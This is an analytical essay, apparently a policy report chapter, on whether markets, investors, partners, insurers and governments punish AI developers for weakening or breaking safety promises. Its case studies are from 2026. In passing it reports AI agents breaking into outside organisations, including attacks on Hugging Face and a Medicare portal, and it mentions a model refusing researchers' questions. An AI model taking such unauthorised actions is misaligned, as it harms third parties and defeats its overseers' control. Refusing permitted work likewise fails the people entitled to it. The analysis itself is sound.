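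Some customers would prefer weaker safeguards. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found violating its usage policies or commercial terms, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Anthropic could lose some of that revenue if it enforced those rules more strictly.

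### One promise weakened and another kept

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development. It refused the Pentagon's demands the same week, despite threats from the government, so customers saw it weaken one promise and keep another. In Eadicicco and Goldman's *What the Anthropic AI safety saga is really all about*, Owen Daniels of Georgetown University said the biggest near-term effect would probably be on how much customers valued and trusted the company.

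Ramp Economics Lab's *What drives AI adoption?* (2026) reports that the share of Ramp's businesses that paid Anthropic rose from 24.4 to 30.6 per cent in March, the largest monthly gain on record. Buyers may not have noticed or cared that Anthropic had dropped the pause commitment. They may also have disliked the change less than they admired Anthropic's stand against the Pentagon.

It's also possible that neither event made much difference, since February's gain had been a record too. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's share was only 7.94 per cent in April 2025, and that by February 2026 it was already winning about 70 per cent of its contests with OpenAI for first-time business buyers of AI.

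To separate these explanations, researchers would need customers who had heard of only one of the two events, or a longer gap between them. Only three days passed between the new policy and the news that led people to download Claude. Many of those users may never have heard of the Responsible Scaling Policy.

OpenAI's figures are also hard to interpret. Its share of Ramp's businesses barely changed in March, just after the Pentagon deal, but fell by 2.9 percentage points in April to 32.3 per cent, according to Ramp Economics Lab. Businesses that left in April might have objected to the deal and waited for their subscriptions to run out, or they might have preferred Claude and waited for the same reason.

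### After the Hugging Face attack

Business buyers had a good chance of hearing about the July attack on Hugging Face, a safety failure that may also have involved broken promises. The press covered it widely, and OpenAI publicly slowed its training while it improved security, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*.

The share of Ramp's businesses that paid each company was as follows:

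| Month in 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| June | 39.5% | 42.4% |
| July, when the attack became public | 39.7% | 43.5% |
| August | 39.5% | 43.6% |
| September | 40.6% | 43.8% |
| October | 40.6% | 44.8% |

The October figures come from *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026). The June and August figures follow from the monthly changes Ramp published, and Ramp sometimes revises its data. These levels don't seem comparable with those from before May.

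OpenAI's share fell by about 0.2 percentage points in August, or roughly 150 businesses in a sample of 70,000. If it had grown as it did in July, it would have been about 0.45 points higher, so by this crude estimate OpenAI had around 1 per cent fewer business customers than it would otherwise have had. By September its share was above that projection. OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model, at the start of that month.

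If any business paused or stopped using OpenAI's models or renegotiated its contract because of the attack, the decision seems to have attracted little publicity. A buyer would have had no particular reason to announce it.

Anthropic was the most obvious alternative for customers who wanted to leave OpenAI for a safer developer, but it disclosed break-ins by its own models the same month. Buyers compare developers, so a developer loses less business over a safety failure when its rivals have similar failures.

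Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, 45 per cent more than in the previous quarter. Zvi Mowshowitz considered this disappointing for a company that had been growing much faster. He attributes the slowdown to several unpopular Claude models, the data rule for Fable and the strength of Astra. The slowdown is weak evidence of a reputational penalty for the break-ins, because by his account Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI, whose safety failure had been more conspicuous.

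### Penalties that growth can hide

Both developers' revenue grew quickly after these events. Anthropic's stated run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $14 billion on 12 February to over $30 billion on 6 April. By May it was over $47 billion, about 80 per cent of it from businesses, according to PitchBook (2026). Press reports put OpenAI's run rate at over $40 billion on 13 August and nearly $70 billion on 29 September, though the second figure comes from unnamed sources.

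Revenue alone doesn't show whether customers punished either company. A penalty is the difference between what a company earned and what it would have earned if it had kept its promise or avoided the safety failure, and nobody can observe the second amount. Both companies also released better models in the same months, which would have increased their revenue whatever customers thought of their conduct.

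When revenue grows this fast, even a large penalty from customers would be hard to see. Anthropic's run rate doubled about every seven weeks between 12 February and 6 April. If customers had withdrawn a tenth of their spending in protest, the company would have reached $30 billion only about a week later than it did.

Penalties are even harder to detect when customers use several suppliers. Suppose a hospital spends $10 million a year on AI, $8 million with Northgate and $2 million with a rival. Northgate breaks a promise, and the hospital cuts Northgate's share of its spending from 80 to 50 per cent. Over the same year, the hospital finds many new uses for AI and doubles its AI budget to $20 million. Northgate's income from the hospital rises from $8 million to $10 million, although it would have been $16 million without the breach.

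The hospital has penalised Northgate severely, but it appears in Northgate's accounts as a customer spending 25 per cent more. Ramp would count the hospital as a paying customer of both developers throughout. Unless the hospital explains its decision, even Northgate may not realise that the breach cost it $6 million, in which case the loss gives it no reason to keep its next promise more carefully.

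Customers can easily make this kind of quiet cut. About 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who paid by how much they used its models, The Indian Express reports. The company's prospectus also gives a net revenue retention rate of about 900 per cent, which means that a group of customers spent about $900 for every $100 it had spent a year earlier. That figure already subtracts the spending lost when customers left or cut back, but readers cannot tell from it how many did so or why.

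A customer can also stay and demand a lower price. Kharazian found that the average price of a million tokens fell by 21 per cent in one month in the autumn of 2026. If some buyers won discounts because they trusted a developer less, those discounts would be hard to distinguish from price cuts caused by ordinary competition.

Ramp's figures count every business equally, so they could miss a penalty from the largest buyers. PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Get 80% of Revenue From 1% of Customers* cites Ramp data showing that both developers get most of their business revenue from a tiny group of customers. A few of those customers could cut their spending sharply without changing the number of businesses that pay.

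Very large customers are the best placed to enforce a promise. Small buyers have reason to wait for others to act, but a very large one can threaten the developer alone and in private. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about 36 per cent of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 and 21 per cent in the third.

The five customers' share of revenue fell because other customers' spending grew faster. The Indian Express reports that revenue from each of the five reached a record in the third quarter, after Anthropic had dropped its pause commitment and disclosed the break-ins. They may have complained privately or spent less than they otherwise would have, but none cut its spending.

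## Do investors and business partners penalise weakened or broken promises?

Some of Anthropic's largest customers are also its suppliers or shareholders. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that two business customers, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, provide about a fifth of its revenue. Both also rent computing power to Anthropic, and Microsoft bought shares in it in November 2026. Amazon and Google sell it computing power, offer Claude to their own cloud customers and each own a stake worth more than $100 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Companies with this many ties to a developer can punish it in several ways, but most of these punishments would also be expensive for the companies themselves.

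### How they could punish

An investor who trusts a developer less can pay less for its shares. Suppose Northgate needs $10 billion and investors value it at $100 billion, including the new money, so they receive 10 per cent of the company. If breaking a promise lowers the valuation to $80 billion, Northgate has to give up 12.5 per cent to raise the same amount. Shares held by existing owners also fall in value, including those of staff paid partly in shares.

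Investors can also make Northgate's promise a condition of their funding contract. They might pay the $10 billion in stages, releasing each payment only after outside testers confirm that they had their 30 days with the latest model.

Shareholders with voting rights can try to replace directors, or demand a report on how the company keeps its promises. They can also sue if the company misled them and they lost money when the truth came out. Any damages would be a legal penalty, but the fall in the share price that prompted the lawsuit might be partly reputational.

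Business partners can penalise a developer in other ways. A cloud provider can refuse to renew a contract for computing power or stop offering the developer's models to its own customers. An insurer can charge a higher premium or refuse to cover some kinds of harm.

### Valuations before and after

Anthropic and OpenAI both raised money in 2026, or tried to, on either side of events that might have worried investors.

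| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 February | Anthropic raises money at a valuation of $380 billion |
| 24 February | Anthropic drops its commitment to pause |
| March | OpenAI raises money at $852 billion |
| 28 May | Anthropic raises money at $965 billion |
| July | Both companies learn that their models have broken into outside organisations |
| Late September | OpenAI reportedly seeks money at about $1.4 trillion |
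| 18 November | Anthropic sets the price of its public share sale, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion |

NPR's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public* gives the figures for March and May. The September figure comes from a Bloomberg report relayed by Reuters. It is the amount OpenAI was reportedly asking for, and investors may eventually pay a different amount.

Anthropic's valuation rose by 154 per cent in the 15 weeks between its two private funding rounds, so dropping the pause commitment didn't stop it from raising money on excellent terms. Companies that US authorities caught publishing false accounts lost an average of a quarter of their value in a day. Anthropic's May valuation makes it unlikely that investors penalised it that heavily.

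A smaller penalty could easily have gone unnoticed. British financial firms that wronged their customers or investors lost an average of 2.3 per cent of their market value to reputational damage. For Anthropic in May, that would have been about $22 billion, too little to detect within a rise of $585 billion.

Anthropic's revenue grew even faster than its valuation, so investors paid about $27 for every dollar of its annual revenue run rate in February and at most $21 in May. Investors usually pay less per dollar of revenue as a company grows, because less of its growth lies ahead, so this fall need not be a penalty. OpenAI's reported target valuation in September works out at about $20 per dollar, if its run rate was close to $70 billion.

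The price in a private funding round also depends only on the investors who took part. An investor who refused because Anthropic had weakened its policy would have had no effect on the price if another was ready to take their place. Private companies have no daily share price, so researchers cannot compare the day before the announcement with the day after. Some of the February investors may also have known that the change was coming.

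Investors may also have welcomed the weakening. A commitment to pause could require Anthropic to give up income, and shareholders would bear much of that loss. Suppose investors saw a 5 per cent chance that the commitment would lead to a pause that cost Anthropic a fifth of its value. Removing the commitment would make the company worth about 1 per cent more to them, or $3.8 billion at the February valuation. Investors who thought this way would have rewarded the weakening, unless they also expected it to drive away customers or staff.

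OpenAI's case tests how investors react to a safety failure. Its models attacked Hugging Face, but whether the company also broke a promise is in dispute. If investors do value OpenAI at $1.4 trillion, they will have shown that they expect it to recover from the attack. They might still react badly to proof that it had lied about its safeguards.

### What Anthropic told investors it could lose

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first describe what could go wrong. Anthropic did so in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. The risk factors fill 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 pages of SpaceX's somewhat shorter filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

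Several of the warnings describe a reputational penalty. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic told investors that failing to manage AI safety risks could harm its brand, business and financial results. Anthropic also said it might not detect every harmful use of its models, and IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* lists lost customers, lower revenue and legal liability among the possible results.

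Anthropic expects that other developers' failures could hurt it too. It warned that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could cause "broad reputational damage to the AI industry", a public backlash and sweeping regulation.

Keeping a promise can also damage a company's reputation. In February, Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on military use, and the Pentagon then designated it a supply-chain risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports a warning that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. Customers might delay or abandon purchases, or ask for extra protection in their contracts. The same penalties are supposed to deter a company from breaking its word. A developer whose audiences disagree about what it should do may lose business whichever way it decides.

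Anthropic's warning to investors that comes closest to describing a broken promise concerns its staff. According to the Greek financial site newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, the company said that drifting from its mission could undermine the culture on which its success depends. It named competitive pressure, the departure of senior people and its own rapid growth as possible causes. An engineer who joined Anthropic because of its safety promises can leave for a rival that pays just as well, so employees may be able to punish a weakened promise more easily than shareholders can.

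We can't infer from these warnings how likely Anthropic thinks any of this is. Companies write risk factors largely to protect themselves, since shareholders who were warned of a danger will find it harder to argue later that the company hid it, so lawyers have good reason to include remote possibilities. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks when they go public. The prospectus is better evidence of how Anthropic could lose business than of how much it would lose.

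In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026), a business dean at Tufts University, makes another criticism, that Anthropic counted what AI could cost its shareholders but left out the harm its products could do to everyone else. A prospectus is meant to cover risks to investors, but the omission also fits the pattern in older industries, where harm to strangers cost investors little beyond the legal penalties.

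### The share sale

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each on 18 November, above the range of $70 to $78 it had announced eight days earlier. It increased the number on offer from 825 million to about 980 million and raised $81.3 billion. SpaceX had initially raised $75 billion in June, and its total rose to $85.7 billion when the banks running the sale used their option on extra shares. Anthropic's shares began trading the next day at $111.50. They closed that day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

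Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites reports that investors ordered six times as many shares as were available. Investors often order more shares than they want when they expect to receive only some of them, so true demand was probably lower. But even if many investors had stayed away over safety, Anthropic would still have sold every share, though perhaps at a lower price.

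The $1.5 trillion valuation, which includes shares that Anthropic has promised to staff and others, was well below the $2 trillion that investors and bankers had discussed in early October. Shares in other AI companies had weakened too, so the difference cannot be treated as a reputational penalty. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, attributes the weakness to worries about capital spending and weaker demand, and to investors' impatience for returns.

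Much of the advice to investors focused on those worries too. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* listed nine things to examine before buying, beginning with whether Anthropic could keep its technical lead, obtain enough computing power, withstand a disruption in Taiwan's chip industry and afford its spending commitments. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst named Rolfes discussed how much room Anthropic had for delays in building data centres. A few commentators raised safety. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that investors were funding a race in which AI's capabilities could outpace safety, and called this "a governance issue". But he was talking about the danger itself, not about whether Anthropic keeps its promises.

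On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei made a new safety promise to investors and the public. In a message quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he wrote that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure" and would pace the training and deployment of its systems for as long as it needed to be confident that they were safe and would stay under human control.

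The new promise covers some of the same ground as the pause commitment that Anthropic dropped nine months earlier, but without capability thresholds or a list of required safeguards. Anthropic decides for itself when it is confident enough, so outsiders would struggle to prove a breach. After reading the prospectus, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic would slow frontier AI development only alongside the rest of the industry. He also thought that it had played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The new promise can be reconciled with his reading of the prospectus, since a company can hold back a model it considers unsafe without trying to slow the whole field. But an investor who had read both documents could reasonably wonder how long a delay Anthropic would accept if its rivals kept going.

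### Votes, lawsuits and share prices

Anthropic's public shareholders can do little about a broken promise at its annual meeting. The company's seven co-founders jointly control a special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Most business partners that own shares hold a class with no votes. Anthropic warned that voting shareholders might find it difficult to replace its directors and managers, according to Jarvis (2026) in *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*.

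This arrangement also protects safety promises from shareholders, because investors who wanted Anthropic to skip a test and release a model sooner couldn't outvote the founders. Whether that makes the company's promises more reliable depends on the founders and the trustees. Mowshowitz adds that the founders can overrule the trustees with enough employee support.

Founders also hold most of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and at Meta. Microsoft's shareholders have more influence, but they have used it cautiously. In December 2023 they rejected a proposal for a report on the risks of misinformation produced with AI, with about 21 per cent of votes in favour. The proposal asked Microsoft for information and did not accuse it of breaking a promise.

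A dissatisfied shareholder can sell, but this takes no money from the company because the buyer pays the shareholder. The share price also barely moves if plenty of other people want the shares. A lower share price hurts the company later, when it next sells shares or uses them to pay staff. Anthropic is unlikely to need new investors soon. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and has since raised about $105 billion more from the public offering and a private sale of shares to business partners. Together, these sums are more than three times the $69.8 billion it has committed to pay for purchases and rent within a year.

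Anthropic is more exposed over the longer term. Its commitments total about $895 billion, nearly four times the money it has available. It will have to cover the rest from revenue or further fundraising, so a lasting loss of investors' trust could become very expensive.

Lenders might care about a broken promise sooner than shareholders do. Shareholders gain if the breach is profitable, whereas a lender receives the same interest either way and could lose money if the breach leads to a ruinous lawsuit. If Northgate borrowed $10 billion, a rise of one percentage point in its interest rate would cost it $100 million a year. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's bonds are rated one notch below investment grade, the category for borrowers that rating agencies consider fairly safe. That could easily be due to its huge financial commitments and short history, so the rating is weak evidence of how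 lenders see its safety promises.

Shareholder lawsuits could deter false promises even where votes can't, but they could also deter useful ones. Anthropic warned investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". Courts often dismiss claims based on vague expressions of good intent, so a company that fears being sued is safer promising to take care than promising to give outside testers 30 days. Outsiders would find the vaguer promise harder to check. A coalition of advocacy groups, not shareholders, brought the best-known private lawsuit over catastrophic risk, which alleges that Anthropic and other developers knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm.

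For developers that belong to a large listed company, share prices give a daily measure of investors' opinion but a poor measure of how investors react to a single promise. Alphabet dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance on 4 February 2025. The same day, it reported disappointing revenue from its cloud business and announced plans to spend about $75 billion that year. Its shares fell by about 7 per cent the next day. The bad financial news probably explains most of the fall, but an event study cannot separate its effect from any effect of dropping the pledge, because both became public within hours.

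A small penalty would be hard to detect even on a day with little other news. Shares in large technology companies often move by 1 or 2 per cent for no obvious reason, and Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft earn only part of their income from AI models. Anthropic earns nearly all its revenue from its models, so its shares should show a penalty more clearly, but researchers will need months of prices to learn how they normally move.

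### Partners that would pay for leaving

Anthropic needs enormous amounts of computing power, and the companies that provide it could do far more damage than most customers by walking away. Long contracts give them strong reasons to stay. In April Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The same article gives the figure below for SpaceX's AI business, and Mowshowitz's review of the prospectus gives those for Google and Microsoft:

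| Supplier | What Anthropic has agreed to spend | Other ties |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $111 billion | Shareholder, rival developer |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | Shareholder, rival developer |
| Microsoft | $31 billion | Shareholder, rival developer, probably a large customer |
| SpaceX's AI business | Up to $120.5 billion | Rival developer, probably a large customer |

If Amazon ended its contract with Anthropic over a broken safety promise, it would give up an average of $11 billion a year in sales. If the news also cut Anthropic's value by a tenth, Amazon would lose more than $10 billion on its Anthropic shares. It would have to find another model for the cloud customers who use Claude, and Anthropic might sue it for breach of contract. In return, developers would become slightly more likely to keep their promises, a benefit Amazon would share with everyone else.

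The contracts also protect suppliers from damage to Anthropic's reputation. Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft the agreed sums "regardless of actual usage", and it cannot cancel most of its computing contracts. If it lost a fifth of its customers after a scandal, these suppliers would still be paid as long as Anthropic had the money. They therefore have much less reason to worry about a broken safety promise that embarrasses Anthropic than about one that might bankrupt it.

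Other partners have taken on more of the risk. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors describes a separate company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The chip maker Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion of that company's debt of about $35 billion. If Anthropic stopped paying rent, Broadcom might have to repay the lenders. Broadcom therefore has good reason to want Anthropic to avoid disasters, but equally good reason not to punish it in public, since that could cause a crisis.

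SpaceX may be freer to leave. Its prospectus describes an earlier version of its agreement with Anthropic, worth $1.25 billion a month, which either company could cancel with 90 days' notice. The companies have since expanded the agreement to about $3.1 billion a month. If they kept the cancellation clause, SpaceX could threaten to withdraw, and doing so would not breach the contract.

A shortage of computing power makes such a threat more believable. A supplier whose data centres are in high demand could replace Anthropic's payments fairly quickly, while Anthropic might have to limit its customers' usage or pay more elsewhere. Anthropic has reduced this danger by using several suppliers. Morningstar's analyst said this gives it more room for error than a smaller developer would have.

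Suppliers of computing power may not want developers to keep every promise, however, because a developer that pauses training needs less of it. Many suppliers also compete with Anthropic, which warned investors that cloud providers could favour their own models in pricing, placement or access to computing capacity. A cloud provider that dropped Claude after a broken promise might be acting on principle, or it might be using the broken promise as an excuse to remove a competitor. If partners treat developers badly for commercial reasons whether or not the developers keep their promises, fear of losing a partner gives developers no reason to keep them.

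Judging by what is public, partners moved closer to Anthropic in the months after it dropped the pause commitment. The Amazon agreement followed in April. Anthropic signed or amended its agreements with SpaceX's AI business between May and October, and disclosed the July break-ins during the same period. In November AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC together bought $26 billion of its shares in the private sale. These deals could still have included undisclosed penalties. A supplier, for example, could have demanded security audits or a higher price, and neither company would have had much reason to announce it.

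### Insurers are withdrawing from everyone

Insurers look like a promising audience because they pay when things go wrong. An insurer that believed Northgate's outside tests prevented accidents might charge Northgate $200 million a year if it ran them and $300 million if it didn't. Northgate would then save $100 million a year by keeping its promise, and the insurer would have a reason to check that it did. LawAI makes a related point about fire insurance. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours but gets nothing for protecting them, whereas an insurer that covers the whole neighbourhood saves money whenever a fire doesn't spread.

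Insurers have reacted to AI mainly by refusing to cover it. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that US state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. According to Bloomberg Law, insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026.

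These exclusions apply to businesses of all kinds, including many that only use AI, and they apply equally to developers that keep their promises and those that break them. If no insurer will cover Northgate on any terms, the $100 million difference between the two premiums disappears, and so does the incentive to run the tests.

AI developers also have trouble buying enough insurance. Semafor reported in October 2025 that insurers lacked the capacity for risks of this size, and that Anthropic would pay part of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the damage from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover. It also called the market for AI insurance "nascent and evolving", as National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* notes.

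*Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed rising costs for directors' and officers' insurance, which pays when someone sues the people who run a company. Insurers might have raised the price partly because of how they judged Anthropic's conduct. But any company preparing to sell shares to the public faces a greater risk of shareholder lawsuits, and insurers would have charged more for that reason alone.

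## Do governments penalise weakened or broken promises?

Governments can hurt an AI developer in ways that insurers and shareholders cannot, because they deal with it in three roles. As a buyer of AI services, a government can take its business elsewhere. As an investigator, it can demand documents and question executives. As a lawmaker, it can ban conduct and punish companies that violate the ban.

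A government imposes a reputational penalty only when it changes its own dealings with the developer. Suppose a defence ministry spends $300 million a year with Northgate and cancels its contracts after learning that Northgate cut its outside testing short. The cancellation is a reputational penalty because the ministry is acting as a customer. If a regulator also fines Northgate $1 million for misleading the public, the fine is legal enforcement. An investigation by itself is neither a reputational penalty nor legal enforcement. Northgate has to pay some legal fees and its executives have to spend time on the investigation, but it loses business only if the findings put customers off.

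The distinction is less clear where officials have discretion, for example over export licences or how closely to inspect a company. Regulators apparently rewarded companies for joining the US pollution programme 33/50 by scrutinising them less. AI developers may similarly gain or lose favours depending on whether officials trust them.

### Anthropic's two limits

In the most fully documented case of a government punishing an AI developer over a safety promise, the developer had kept the promise. Most of the facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

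US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI kills without human control. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits, which existed only in the contract.

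The limits caused no trouble at first. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret security clearance and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it demanded a new clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

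On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would stop other agencies from working with it and label it a supply-chain risk, which would let the Pentagon exclude it on security grounds. Alternatively, he might treat Anthropic as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

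Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave those that depended on it six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Within about a week the Treasury had removed Claude from its systems, and several other agencies had blocked or suspended it.

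### Why the government objected

The government mainly argued that the president and his appointees, not a supplier, should decide how the military fights. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. He wanted access for every lawful purpose, which would leave Congress and the courts to set the limits.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, made a more practical case in a CNBC interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for battlefield management and weapons development. He argued that because weapons developers are part of the Pentagon's supply chain, a model they could not use was a risk to that chain. He described broader restrictions than the two limits in the court record.

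In his memorandum justifying the designation, Michael also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He complained that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a limit. An officer who needs an answer within minutes could reasonably object to that arrangement.

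The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, supported the government on this point. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that a company may decline the government's business, but that a supplier of critical technology creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses.

Judge Rita Lin of the California court found little evidence for the fear of sabotage. Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Michael had also emailed Amodei the day after the designation to say they were "very close here" on a contract.

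### Two designations and two rulings

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two different laws. Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts, which reached opposite results, so news reports about the litigation can seem to contradict each other.

| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
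| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Must the supplier have a hostile motive? | Yes | No, according to the majority |

Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the appeals court did not dispute Judge Lin's reading of the first law, but held that the second law also covers a well-meaning supplier whose product might fail when the military needs it. The majority relied partly on an incident in which Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but said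 the risk depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. The ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the government. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* records that government lawyers conceded during the first case that contractors could use Claude for other customers.

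On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considered a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

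The litigation also raises the question of whether the government punished Anthropic for keeping its limits or for talking about them publicly. Judge Lin concluded that officials were retaliating against Anthropic's public criticism, since the private talks had been respectful and Hegseth first threatened the designation after the dispute reached the press. The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without saying anything in public. Companies that fear being punished for speaking publicly may say less about their promises, which would make those promises harder for outsiders to check.

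### What it cost to keep the promise

Contracts with US government agencies bring in less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. One per cent of the company's third-quarter revenue would be $168 million. If Northgate were certain that a breach would permanently cost it 1 per cent of its business, the threat would deter only breaches that gained it up to $900 million.

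Hegseth's order threatened much more revenue because it told other companies to drop Anthropic too. Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the full ban would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the ban. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract replaced Claude with a rival model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

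These estimates are Anthropic's own, although the government did not rebut them in that case. The California court suspended the orders on 26 March, so much of the predicted loss may never have occurred. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the second designation. It described the danger to Anthropic as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm", MeriTalk reported.

Judge Lin's ruling separates the reputational part of the punishment from the rest. Like any buyer, the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. But when it ordered contractors to abandon Anthropic even in work unrelated to the military, it used the power of the state to forbid others to buy, which a private customer can't do.

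A reputation for keeping promises is valuable only with audiences that want those promises kept. If a company would be punished for keeping a promise, avoiding that punishment adds to the gain from breaking it. Suppose Northgate could earn an extra $1.5 billion by cutting its outside testing short, but doing so would lose it an expected $2.25 billion in business, so it keeps its promise. If a government then threatens to withdraw contracts worth $1 billion unless Northgate drops the testing, the gain from breaking the promise rises to $2.5 billion. That exceeds the expected loss, so Northgate breaks it.

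Other audiences may reward a company for resisting. Consumers rushed to download Claude after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. Eadicicco and Goldman compare the dispute with Apple's refusal to help investigators unlock a killer's iPhone. Apple faced heavy criticism, including from Trump, then a presidential candidate, but privacy later became part of its brand. However, Apple was protecting its own customers, while Anthropic's limits also protect people who may never be its customers.

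### Inquiries after breaches and failures

Governments and legislators have reacted to several possible breaches and safety failures with complaints or investigations.

| Response | What prompted it | Was a promise at issue? | Known loss of contracts, access or money |
|---|---|---|---|
| British parliamentarians' complaint, 2025 | Google's late safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes, the Seoul commitments | None |
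| Senator Josh Hawley's inquiry, September 2026 | The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents | Disputed, but the attack was a safety failure in any case | None |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) probe of AI companies, 2026 | Not public in detail | Unclear | None |
| Australian hearing, October 2026 | Intrusion into a Medicare portal by OpenAI's agents | Mainly a safety failure and slow reporting | None |

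The British complaint is the clearest test of how officials respond to an alleged breach. Sixty parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the commitments it made in Seoul. Google replied that it was honouring them. The signatories could embarrass Google, but as individual legislators they had no contracts with the company that they could cancel.

The FTC probe could matter more because the agency polices deceptive business practices, including false claims about safety. Hawley's inquiry and the Australian hearing could also uncover evidence that changes how customers or ministers treat OpenAI. A company might spend heavily on preventing such inquiries even if it never lost a contract because of one, so the lack of known losses doesn't prove that inquiries have no effect.

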